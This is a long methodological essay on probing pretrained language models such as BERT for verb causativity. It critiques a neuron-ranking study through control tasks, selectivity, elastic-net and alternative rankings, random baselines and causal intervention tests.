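A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from before BERT, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network does almost as well on random labels as on real ones, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

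Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read there. The causativity study compares layers by accuracy alone, so its results could have the same problem.

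A linear probe can still memorise labels, particularly if it has thousands of inputs. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained the same general kind of probe as the causativity study, on the same number of BERT neurons, 9,984. It scored 96.04% on parts of speech with a selectivity of only 14.45, and 92.09% on labels for word meaning with a selectivity of 5.77, so its accuracy on the random labels must have been about 82% and 86%. When they gave the probe only 400 selected neurons, selectivity rose to 31.68 and 27.17. Hassan Sajjad also worked on the causativity study a year later, but it reports no control task.

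Hewitt and Liang also increased selectivity by limiting the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, so that it had to rely on a few combinations of neurons. For parts of speech, training on fewer sentences helped too, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not reliably help.

### Random labels for verbs

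A control task for causativity would assign a random label to each verb, and each sentence would take its verb's label. For example, "surprise" might be labeled "noncausative" and "contain" might be labeled "causative". The researchers would then train the same probe on the same sentences with these labels.

BERT's score on the second dataset was 89.48%. If the probe scored 85% on the random labels, its selectivity would be about 4.5 percentage points, and the original score would be weak evidence about causativity. If it scored 60%, its selectivity would be about 29 points, and it would have to be using something that causative verbs share. That might still not be causation, but a similarity between the verbs of one VerbNet class, for example.

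Frequent verbs complicate the control. "Have" alone accounts for about 11% of the third dataset's test sentences, so one random choice would set the label for all of them. Researchers should repeat the control with many random assignments and keep both labels equally common. They should also report separate results for verbs seen in training, because memorisation can't help with unseen verbs.

The result is hard to predict from Durrani and colleagues' work because they probed each word's own vector. The [CLS] vector mixes information from the whole sentence, which may make it harder for a probe to identify the verb and memorise its label.

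*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the labels of individual training examples. This control would not show whether a causativity probe had memorised verbs, because different sentences with "surprise" would get different labels, leaving no consistent label to memorise. The probe would score about 50% on the control even if it had only memorised verbs on the real task.

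Alternating verbs need a second control, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design that would suit them. Its probes take a model's internal state from some point in a chain of reasoning and predict whether transplanting that state will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so they detected more than position.

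For causativity, the control would shuffle labels within each verb instead of each position. The 31 test sentences with "open" would still have 25 causative and six noncausative labels, but in random order. The training labels would be shuffled the same way. A probe could still learn that "open" is usually causative, but it would do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones only if it could distinguish one use of "open" from another. This control works only for alternating verbs. The labels for "surprise" are all "causative", so shuffling them changes nothing.

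### Disagreements about selectivity

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the way control tasks are constructed. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label. The best way to solve the control task is therefore simply to memorise each word's label, which makes it unlike the real task and possibly easier. This objection is weaker for the first two causativity datasets, where each verb's real label also stays the same. It is stronger for alternating verbs, which is another reason to use the shuffled control for them.

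*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. This made it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, since the model's representations may also make those labels easier to learn.

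Others measure how efficiently a probe learns. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the length of the message needed to send all the labels to somebody who already has the vectors. The message can be short if causative sentences share a simple pattern, because it only has to describe that pattern, whereas arbitrary labels have to be specified verb by verb. The message length reflects both how well the probe does and how hard it was to train, and the paper argues that this method requires less adjustment of the probe's settings than selectivity does.

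### What a selective probe could still get wrong

Even a highly selective probe may be detecting something other than causation. A probe that detected direct objects would be selective, because it would do well on the real labels of alternating verbs and badly on random ones, but it would also label "Kim ate an apple" as causative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property being probed, which is too strong a claim for causativity.

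When a probe distinguishes two sets of texts, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires one comparison using random labels and another using the best classifier that researchers can build from superficial differences between the sets. In one of its tests, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat a classifier that uses only the words by at least ten percentage points.

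No probe could pass such a test on the 2021 causativity data, because the verb lists and a check for objects already predict every label. The comparison is useful only if superficial cues sometimes give the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 misleadingly worded questions to test whether Llama 3.1 8B's activations reveal which abilities a question requires. The probes were right 79% of the time on the aspect that the wording disguised, compared with about 62% for classifiers given only the text. A causativity test could similarly use sentences like "Kim ate an apple" and "Everything about them intimidates".

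A probe can also be tested on sentences unlike those it was trained on. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon at a time and tested them on others. Accuracy was higher when the training and test sentences were similar in length and wording, but it stayed well above chance after the analysis removed the effect of similarity. A causativity probe could be tested in a similar way by training it on verbs of emotion and testing it on verbs of breaking.

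A probe that passed all these tests would still not identify the neurons responsible. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used two methods to find directions in a model's activations that separate three kinds of failure on medical questions. The directions were clearly different, but the classifiers based on them had nearly the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with about a third for guessing. Two causativity probes with the same accuracy could likewise give their largest weights to different neurons.

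## Ranking neurons by their tie to the property

Seyffarth and colleagues used the weights of a linear probe to rank neurons by how much they help to predict causativity. The further a neuron's weight is from zero, the more its activation affects the probe's score, so a small change in the activation of a heavily weighted neuron can change the predicted label. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues developed this method, linguistic correlation analysis (LCA), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), using translation and language models with older designs than BERT's.

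### How LCA works

LCA starts by joining the [CLS] vectors from all the layers end to end, which gives 9,984 numbers per sentence for BERT. A linear probe then learns to predict the labels from these numbers, using a loss with two extra terms:

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, and the others are penalties on the weights. The L1 penalty, Σ|w|, sums their absolute values, and the L2 penalty, Σw², sums their squares. Together they are called the elastic net. Researchers choose λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much each penalty counts. A neuron keeps a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

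The penalties have different effects on neurons that carry the same information. Suppose that neuron B's activation is always 0.9 times neuron A's, and that the probe predicts best when

w_A + 0.9w_B = 2

The probe could give A a weight of 2 and ignore B, give B a weight of 2.22 and ignore A, or use both. The predictions would be the same, so only the penalties matter. Under L1, using A alone costs 2, which is the cheapest option. Under L2, using A alone costs 4, but two weights of about 1 cost only 2.21 in total. The elastic net falls in between:

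| Penalty | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Elastic net, with λ₁ ten times λ₂ | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| L2 only | 1.10 | 0.99 |

(In a real probe, the penalties would also shrink the weights overall, which this example ignores.)

With L1 alone, B would rank at the bottom, alongside neurons that carry no information about causativity, even though it carries all the information that A does. L1 is therefore suited to finding a few specialised neurons, and L2 to finding groups of neurons that vary together. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected networks to contain both. They set λ₁ and λ₂ to the same value, as did Seyffarth and colleagues. The L1 penalty then has more effect on weights below 0.5, and the L2 penalty on larger ones. Most weights in a probe with thousands of inputs are probably small, so L1 is likely to have more influence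 on the ranking.

After training, LCA sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. The sign doesn't matter, because a neuron reliably low in causative sentences is as informative as one reliably high. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) criticise the original algorithm for taking equal numbers of neurons for each label in tasks with many labels. If a label has only two important neurons, useless ones move up the ranking. This is largely not a problem for causativity, which has only two labels, because the weights for one mirror the weights for the other.

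The last step is to train a new probe on only the top-ranked neurons. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues added neurons to this set, 1% of the network at a time, until the new probe's accuracy was close enough to that of the probe trained on all neurons.

Retraining the probe on the selected neurons makes a large difference to its accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on semantic tags, which label the meaning of each word in context, for example as a month or a location. A probe on all the neurons of a translation model scored 90.1%. When they kept the top 10% of neurons and set the rest to zero, the same probe scored 51.5%, but a new probe trained on the top 10% alone scored 85.6%. The original probe had fitted its weights to all the neurons together, so those weights no longer worked well when most of the neurons were set to zero. The causativity study reports accuracy after retraining,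 so its figures measure how well a probe can do with the selected neurons, not how much the original probe depended on them.

### Scale and penalty size

In the example, B ranked below A under L1 only because its activations were 10% smaller. A neuron with smaller activations needs a larger weight to affect the score as much, and the penalty increases with the weight. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspect that rankings by weight are sensitive to differences in variance, correlated neurons and the choice of penalty.

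This is a particular concern when the neurons come from several layers. Sajjad and colleagues note that neurons' variance differs strikingly between layers, and they recommend rescaling each neuron to the same mean and spread before probing. Seyffarth and colleagues don't mention rescaling, so their ranking may partly reflect the typical size of activations in each layer.

The causativity paper is also inconsistent about the penalties. It gives 0.00001 for both λ₁ and λ₂ in its description of the method, the value that Dalvi and colleagues recommended, but 0.0001 in its experimental settings. One of these is presumably a misprint, but the choice could affect both accuracy and the ranking. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on English parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.01% with no penalty to 93.40% at 0.00001 and 90.85% at 0.0001. The larger value would also shrink more weights towards zero,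 which could change the order of the neurons.

Durrani and colleagues found choosing these values by hand cumbersome and error-prone, so in 2020 they replaced it with a search for the values that maximise

S = 0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_none − A_penalty)

A_top is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20% of neurons, and A_bottom is its accuracy with only the bottom 20%. With all the neurons, its accuracy is A_none without the penalties and A_penalty with them. The formula favours penalties that separate useful neurons from useless ones without losing much accuracy. For causativity, Seyffarth and colleagues used recommended penalty values instead of searching for them.

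### Ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a simpler method called Probeless. For two labels, a neuron's score is

score = |mean activation in causative sentences − mean activation in noncausative sentences|

Ranking neurons this way requires no training and no choice of penalty. Neurons A and B would both rank high, since B's score would be 0.9 times A's. The method is therefore useful for finding every neuron that distinguishes the two classes by itself, including redundant ones.

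However, Probeless compares only averages. A neuron that averages 5 in causative sentences and 4 in noncausative ones gets a score of 1, even if its activation varies from −20 to 30 within each class. A neuron whose activation is always 0.1 in causative sentences and −0.1 in noncausative ones separates them perfectly but scores only 0.2.

Probeless can also miss neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron C's activation reflects both causativity and sentence length, while neuron D's reflects length alone. A linear probe can subtract D from C to remove the effect of length, so both neurons get substantial weights. But if causative and noncausative sentences have the same average length, D's Probeless score is zero. Sajjad and colleagues make the same objection to methods based on corpus statistics in general, because these methods consider each neuron separately.

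Another such method uses intersection over union (IoU). It counts a neuron as active in a sentence if its activation is above a threshold, and then measures how well the active sentences match the causative ones:

IoU = (causative sentences in which the neuron is active) / (sentences that are causative, or in which the neuron is active, or both)

In a test set with 2,500 causative and 2,500 noncausative sentences, a neuron that is active in 1,500 causative and 500 noncausative sentences has an IoU of 1,500/3,000, or 0.5. A neuron that is active in every sentence also scores 0.5 (2,500/5,000), although its activity doesn't distinguish causative sentences from noncausative ones. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that IoU may select such neurons. Setting a separate threshold for each neuron, so that all neurons are active equally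 often, would prevent this, but IoU would still miss neurons whose activation is unusually low in causative sentences.

Fan and colleagues used IoU to rank neurons for a given concept, but Mu and Andreas had introduced it in 2020 to find a description for a given neuron. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that these descriptions are logical rules, which can combine the presence of particular words or parts of speech using "and", "or" and "not". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still builds on IoU.

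Researchers could use rules of this kind to study causativity by comparing a neuron's IoU for "the sentence is causative" with its IoU for "the verb has a direct object". If the second rule fits better, the neuron is probably detecting direct objects. The comparison would need sentences like "Kim ate an apple", which has a direct object but isn't causative, because both rules apply to the same sentences among the alternating verbs in the 2021 data.

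### Adding neurons one at a time

None of these methods directly tests which set of neurons works best. There are too many sets of 1,000 neurons to try them all, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues build one greedily. They start with the best single neuron, then repeatedly add the neuron that improves the set most. With ordinary probes, ranking all 9,984 neurons this way would take almost 50 million training runs.

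They avoid this by assuming that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. They estimate each neuron's mean and how each pair of neurons varies together. This gives the distribution for any subset S of the neurons without further training, since they can simply leave out the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label from the activations a_S:

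P(causative | a_S) = p(a_S | causative) P(causative) / p(a_S)

At each step, the method adds the neuron that, together with those already chosen, gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out sentences. A neuron that only repeats information from the chosen ones adds nothing, so the method is suited to finding a small set of neurons that complement each other. It can still miss a pair if neither neuron is useful without the other. In Antverg and Belinkov's comparison, this method gave the best rankings for small sets, but the linear probe gave better ones for large sets.

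The Gaussian probe assumes that activations follow a bell curve, but real activations don't always do so. According to *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), adding a neuron sometimes lowers the probe's estimate of how much information the set contains. The true amount can't fall, so the model must be fitting the larger set badly. For causativity, the method would also have to estimate nearly 50 million pairwise relationships between neurons for each class, from only 20,000 training sentences. Antverg and Belinkov used it on one layer of 768 neurons at a time, which leaves far fewer pairs to estimate.

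### The 10% result

Seyffarth and colleagues used LCA to look for the smallest set of neurons that would bring a retrained probe within 2% of its accuracy on the whole network. The table gives the number of neurons selected, the accuracy in per cent, and the change from the full probe in percentage points:

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive, exactly five tokens | 1,000: 95.06 (−0.18) | 540: 92.60 (−0.74) | 300: 92.02 (+1.10) |
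| Transitive, 5 to 20 tokens | 1,000: 88.70 (−0.78) | 540: 86.06 (−1.22) | 1,000: 89.24 (+0.40) |
| Transitive and intransitive, with alternating verbs | 1,000: 86.48 (+1.20) | 540: 82.66 (−1.30) | 1,000: 86.80 (+0.80) |

The paper gives DistilBERT's total as 5,372 neurons, but seven layers of 768 make 5,376. The selected set is about 10% of the network in every case except XLNet on the five-token sentences.

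Accuracy rose in four of the nine cases, which the team attributes to removing uninformative neurons. This is plausible, since a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to fit noise in the training data. But the gains are small, and they concern how well the probe learns, not how the language model stores causativity.

The team also seems to have tried only a few set sizes. The criterion allowed a loss of nearly two points, but no set lost more than 1.3, and eight of the nine sets have the same relative size. Smaller sets might therefore also have qualified. Publishing the accuracy for the top 1, 10, 50 and 100 neurons would show how quickly it rises as neurons are added.

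The result is weak evidence that causativity is concentrated in particular neurons. BERT's 1,000 selected neurons outnumber the 768 in a whole layer. If a probe on one of the upper layers came within 2% of the full probe, that layer would meet the criterion with fewer neurons and no ranking. The percentage selected looks small partly because the total counts all thirteen layers, which store much of the same information. XLNet's 300 neurons are better evidence, since they are about 39% of a layer. However, they come from the simplest dataset, in which every sentence has five tokens and the same basic structure, and XLNet needed 1,000 neurons on the other two.

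### How many neurons other properties need

Durrani and colleagues' 2020 study allows a fairly direct comparison, because it applied LCA to the same number of BERT neurons and also reported results with a threshold of two percentage points:

| Property | BERT neurons selected |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 250 |
| Semantic tags | 250 |
| Chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases) | 600 |
| CCG tags (labels for each word's grammatical role) | 698 |
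| Causativity | 1,000 |

Causativity has the largest set of neurons, even though it has only two labels and the other tasks have many. Causativity may be unusually spread out across neurons, but its set could also be larger because its probe used [CLS], where information about the verb may be harder to find, while the other probes used each word's own vector. The coarse search may also have inflated causativity's total.

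With a stricter threshold of one percentage point, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, needed 5% of BERT's neurons for semantic tags and 10% for chunking. Among individual labels, determiners such as "the" needed as few as ten neurons, while nouns and verbs needed many more. They suggest that words from large, open categories appear in more varied contexts and so take more neurons to capture. Dalvi and colleagues had found a similar contrast in translation models, where a couple of neurons were enough for months but information about locations was spread across many.

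Some of these neurons look specialised when researchers list the words that activate them most. One neuron in Dalvi and colleagues' study had mostly month names in its top ten, but also "presidential". The top five words for a BERT neuron in the 2023 study were four year numbers, including 1897 and 1918, and the name "Alam". Seyffarth and colleagues don't give such a list for causativity or single out any individual neuron, despite the phrase "causativity neurons" in their title.

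### Where the selected neurons are

LCA selected no neurons from the embedding layer in any causativity experiment, as expected, because the [CLS] embedding never varies. In BERT and DistilBERT, most of the selected neurons came from the higher layers, though not the last one. On the harder datasets, layers 3 and 4 contributed more and the last layer contributed less.

In all three models, LCA selected noticeably fewer neurons from the middle layers (5 and 6 in BERT and XLNet, 3 in DistilBERT) than from the layers on either side. Seyffarth and colleagues suggest that detecting causativity requires information about both words and whole sentences, and that lower layers specialise in words and higher layers in whole sentences. This fits their labels, which depend on the verb and, for alternating verbs, also on the rest of the sentence.

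But the dip could also come from the ranking method. Each block in a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the 300th number after the sixth block often resembles the 300th number after the fifth. The L1 penalty tends to keep only one of two such similar neurons, and differences in scale can decide which. A middle layer could therefore contribute few neurons even if it contains much information about causativity, because the probe uses the same information from a neighbouring layer.

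The separate probes for each layer support this explanation for BERT. The team report a small drop in accuracy in XLNet's middle layers but not in BERT's, although LCA selected few neurons from the middle of either model. Rescaling the activations and repeating the ranking would help show how much of the pattern comes from differences in scale. Removing layers 4 and 7 before ranking would test for redundancy, since LCA should then select more neurons from layers 5 and 6 if those layers contain the same information.

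## Checking that the selected neurons are special

Seyffarth and colleagues found that a probe using 1,000 of BERT's neurons labelled sentences about as accurately as one using all 9,984. Those 1,000 neurons must contain enough information to predict the labels, but the other neurons may contain it too. If a probe did nearly as well with a different 1,000, there would be little reason to call the first set "causativity neurons".

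### Why many sets of neurons can work

A property can be easy to read from a large set of neurons even if no neuron in it is special. Suppose that every neuron's average activation differs slightly between causative and noncausative sentences, by a tenth of its standard deviation (the typical distance between its activation and its average). Suppose also that activations follow a bell curve and that neurons vary independently within each class. A probe that gives *n* such neurons equal weight will then have

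accuracy = Φ(0.05 × √n)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. One neuron gives an accuracy of 52%, hardly better than guessing. A hundred give 69%, and a thousand give 94%. Any thousand will do, because all the neurons are equally informative. LCA would still produce a "top 1,000" from this network, since chance differences in the training sentences would give some neurons larger weights than others.

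Real neurons don't vary independently, so each extra neuron usually adds less than the formula implies. But Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found a similar pattern in image-recognition models. They randomly picked 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of the network ResNet50 and trained a linear probe on them to sort pictures into ten categories. Its accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer. They tested five random picks at each size, and the results barely varied.

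The number of neurons needed to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy depended on the task. A tenth of the neurons was enough for the ten picture categories, but telling apart 102 kinds of flower took 80% of them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. Causativity has only two classes, so a fairly small random set might do well.

Vectors for whole texts, which are closer to [CLS], can also be redundant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that Takeshita and colleagues found that randomly removing up to half of such a vector's numbers harmed classification only slightly. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two recent models lost very little when only the first eight numbers (0.2% of the total) were kept. An older model, E5-large, lost about 13 points with 128 numbers, so redundancy has to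 be measured for each model.

### Random neurons as a baseline

The simplest check is to train the same probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Fan and colleagues did this for parts of speech in BERT. They probed each word's vector one layer at a time, with a separate yes-or-no task for each part of speech and equal numbers of both answers. The best ranking in their comparison came from a linear probe with only the L2 penalty:

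| Neurons used | Best ranking | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

A probe reaches an accuracy of 0.92 with 100 randomly chosen neurons from a layer of 768, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the selected neurons are special. Selection still helps. The accuracy gap between selected and random neurons narrows from 14 points to 6 across the table, but the random sets make about four times as many mistakes as the selected ones at both ends. Fan and colleagues think that the random sets do well because the probe can memorise the task. Redundancy among the neurons would have the same effect, and a control task would help to distinguish the two explanations.

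Seyffarth and colleagues made this comparison for causativity too. They write that LCA's neurons performed "substantially better than random neurons", but they give no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. They also don't say how many random sets they tried.

The best available guide is the 2023 study by Durrani and colleagues, which applied LCA to the same number of BERT neurons. For each task, they trained new probes on the top-ranked neurons, on an equal number of random ones and on the same number from the bottom of the ranking. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

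| Task | Share of neurons | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 5% | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| Semantic tags | 5% | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
| Chunking | 10% | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |

The neurons that LCA ranked as least useful for chunking gave an accuracy of 91.60%, only 3.4 points below that of the best ones. Durrani and colleagues ran the same tests on XLNet and on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for nine combinations of model and task in total. Seyffarth and colleagues selected their neurons by requiring an accuracy within 2% of the whole network's. The random set met that criterion in two of the nine combinations and the bottom set met it in one, so meeting it is weak evidence that a set is special.

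The ranking appears to matter much more if the probe isn't retrained. When Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of the neurons and set the others to zero, the original part-of-speech probe for BERT scored 90.16% with the top neurons, 28.45% with random ones and 16.86% with the bottom ones. But LCA ranks neurons by that probe's own weights, so one would expect a large gap even if the lower-ranked neurons held much the same information.

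The causativity study might have found a larger gap than these, at least for XLNet. Seyffarth and colleagues fine-tuned their models on sentiment, and Durrani and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on a version of the same film reviews. Fine-tuning changed little in BERT, where part-of-speech accuracy with the bottom neurons was still 93.38%. In XLNet, accuracy with the bottom neurons fell from 91.20% to 35.22%, but accuracy with the top neurons was still 95.02%. Fine-tuning seems to have made XLNet much less redundant, which makes its 300 causativity neurons more interesting than BERT's 1,000. However, these figures come from word vectors and a different property, so they can't replace the missing baseline.

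Redundancy also appears in larger and newer models. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, looked for neurons that predict whether a model is about to give a false answer. They studied hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their ranking resembles Probeless but also accounts for how strongly each unit affects the block's output. The selected neurons did better than random ones in very small sets, but random neurons were competitive in larger sets. They conclude that the signal is spread across many neurons.

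For causativity, a random 1,000 of BERT's 9,984 neurons would include about 77 from the embedding layer, whose [CLS] values never change. LCA avoids these, which gives it a small advantage unrelated to finding causativity neurons. It also selects more neurons from the upper layers, where probes do better anyway. Drawing as many random neurons from each layer as LCA selected would remove both advantages. If LCA's set still did clearly better, that would suggest that the particular neurons matter, not just their layers.

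### Separating the ranking from the probe

The score of a set of neurons depends on the probe as well as on the neurons, so badly chosen neurons may score high with a good probe and well-chosen neurons may score low with a poor one. Antverg and Belinkov describe confusing the quality of the probe with the quality of the neurons as the first pitfall of this kind of research. The second, which the next section covers, is assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read.

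To separate the two, they tested seven rankings with both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, using up to 150 of a layer's 768 neurons. The rankings were those produced by LCA, the Gaussian method and Probeless, the reverse of each, with the supposedly worst neurons first, and a random ranking. They probed for 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT. Since not every language has every attribute, this gave 156 configurations.

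Almost half of the configurations gave the results one would hope for. Whichever probe was used, all three rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat all three reversed rankings. The rest followed two stranger patterns. In some, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian probe did better with neurons from a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe failed early, and even with its own top neurons it did worse than the linear probe did with neurons from a random or reversed ranking.

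Antverg and Belinkov attribute the first pattern to memorisation. The Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one, and most of the part-of-speech configurations showed this pattern. Words like "the" nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can gain a lot of accuracy by memorising words. Most verbs in the causativity data also have a fixed label, so a probe could memorise those too. The second pattern arose where few of the informative neurons followed a bell curve, so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly.

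With the probe held fixed, each ranking still generally did better than random neurons, which in turn did better than the reversed ranking. So comparisons between sets of neurons are meaningful if the probe stays the same. Seyffarth and colleagues presumably used the same probe when they compared LCA's neurons with random ones. But they ranked and scored the neurons with the same kind of probe, which favours neurons that suit it. Scoring LCA's set with a Gaussian probe as well, and a Probeless set with both probes, would show whether the advantage depends on that choice.

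### Agreement between ranking methods

Another way to check a ranking is to see whether other methods choose the same neurons. Fan and colleagues propose two scores for this. Both use intersection over union to measure the overlap between two methods' sets of top neurons. A method's average overlap is the mean of its overlaps with all the other methods. Their second score, NeuronVote, takes the order into account. Each of the other methods gives a neuron more points the higher it ranks it, and the points produce a combined ranking. The score is the overlap between the tested method's top neurons and the top of the combined ranking. For parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers, the scores included:

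| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Two sets of 50 neurons with an overlap of 0.258 share about 20 neurons, compared with about three by chance. LCA and Probeless therefore share far more top neurons with the other methods than random rankings do, and in one comparison they shared as many as 66% with each other. LCA was less reliable in the last layer, where its NeuronVote score was 0.391, than in the sixth, where it was 0.544. Probeless's score fell only from 0.550 in the sixth layer to 0.515 in the last.

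But methods can agree because they share a bias. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods may "form a lobby" and outvote a different one. Two of their six methods, LCA and a probe with only the L1 penalty, differ by one term in the loss and shared up to 64% of their top neurons, so each raises the other's score. The Gaussian method could also have scored low because it avoids redundant neurons and picked a different set that is just as informative.

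Even LCA and Probeless, which work quite differently, favour neurons with large activations unless researchers rescale the activations first, and this could explain some of their agreement. The methods also learn from the same labels, so they may all select neurons that respond to direct objects, in which case their agreement would not be evidence about causation.

Any claim of agreement also needs a chance baseline. For two random sets of 1,000 neurons from BERT's 9,984, each neuron in the first set has a 1,000 in 9,984 chance of being in the second, so the expected number of shared neurons is

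1,000 × 1,000 / 9,984 ≈ 100

About 95% of pairs of random selections would share between 82 and 118 neurons. Sharing 100 neurons is an overlap of only 0.05. The baseline rises if both methods select mostly from the same layers. Two methods that chose at random from the same six layers, which contain 4,608 neurons in total, would share about 217. So 217 shared neurons could result solely from the methods selecting from the same layers.

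Researchers can also check whether different datasets lead to the same neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons in one layer, compared with 13 expected by chance. Seyffarth and colleagues selected 1,000 BERT neurons for each of their three datasets but don't report how many the sets had in common. An overlap near 100, about what chance would give, would suggest that LCA had found three of many workable sets. A larger overlap would be more encouraging, although it could partly reflect the many verbs the datasets share.

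### What a convincing report would contain

A convincing case for causativity neurons would start with the accuracy of sets of every size, from a single neuron upwards. One neuron that reached 80% on balanced test sentences would be much stronger evidence than 1,000 that reached 86%. Researchers should choose that neuron using the training sentences, because the best of 9,216 candidates will look good on the sentences used to choose it. They should also report accuracy at each set size separately for alternating verbs, with equal numbers of causative and non-causative uses.

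The same graph should show the reversed ranking and many random sets. If LCA's ranking were no better than random, its set would have about a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 random sets of the same size. But beating random sets shows only that LCA finds informative neurons. If the information is concentrated in a few neurons, LCA's curve should also level off early while the random curves continue to climb.

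The selection should be repeated with different random seeds and different training sentences. The elastic-net loss has a single best solution, so the probe's starting weights should matter little if training runs long enough. The sample of sentences and the fine-tuning of BERT probably matter more. Derogar Odolou and colleagues split their data into three parts, ranked the neurons three times, leaving out a different part each time, and preferred the neurons that were in the top set most often. They also kept all the paraphrases of a fact in the same part. For causativity, all the sentences with a given verb should be kept in the same part, so that a neuron that only detects "surprise" can't be in the top set all three times.

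Researchers should then remove the top 1,000 neurons and train a new probe on the rest. If causativity were confined to the selected neurons, accuracy would fall to about 50%. The chunking results suggest that the fall could be much smaller. For chunking, using only the bottom 10% of neurons gave an accuracy 3.5 points below the full network's, so removing the top 10% should lower accuracy by no more than about 3.5 points. Repeatedly ranking the remaining neurons and removing the top 1,000 would show how many separate sets can be used to detect causativity.

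The last test is whether the neurons transfer to verbs that were not used to choose them. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose neurons on one set of factual questions, then used the same neurons to train and test probes on other questions. A causativity study could likewise choose neurons using verbs of emotion, then train and test a new probe on verbs of breaking. If the neurons only helped the first probe to recognise emotion verbs, the new probe should do no better with them than with random neurons from the same layers.

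## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

A set of neurons encodes causativity if a probe can read it from their activations. The model uses that information if altering it changes the model's output in the expected way. A probe can show that neurons encode causativity, but not that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

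A neuron's activation and the model's output may vary together across sentences only because both depend on the sentence. To rule this out, researchers keep the sentence fixed, change the activation, and see whether the output changes.

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) found that BERT encodes information about relative clauses in layers where it doesn't use it. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is" to agree with "skater", so BERT has to keep track of which words belong to the clause "the officers love". Probes could read this from every layer. The team then altered the vector at the blank as if the blank were inside the clause, which should make "are" more likely. This worked only in layers 5 to 8, where the probability of the wrong verb rose by up to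 14 percentage points. Altering ten random sets of directions had no comparable effect.

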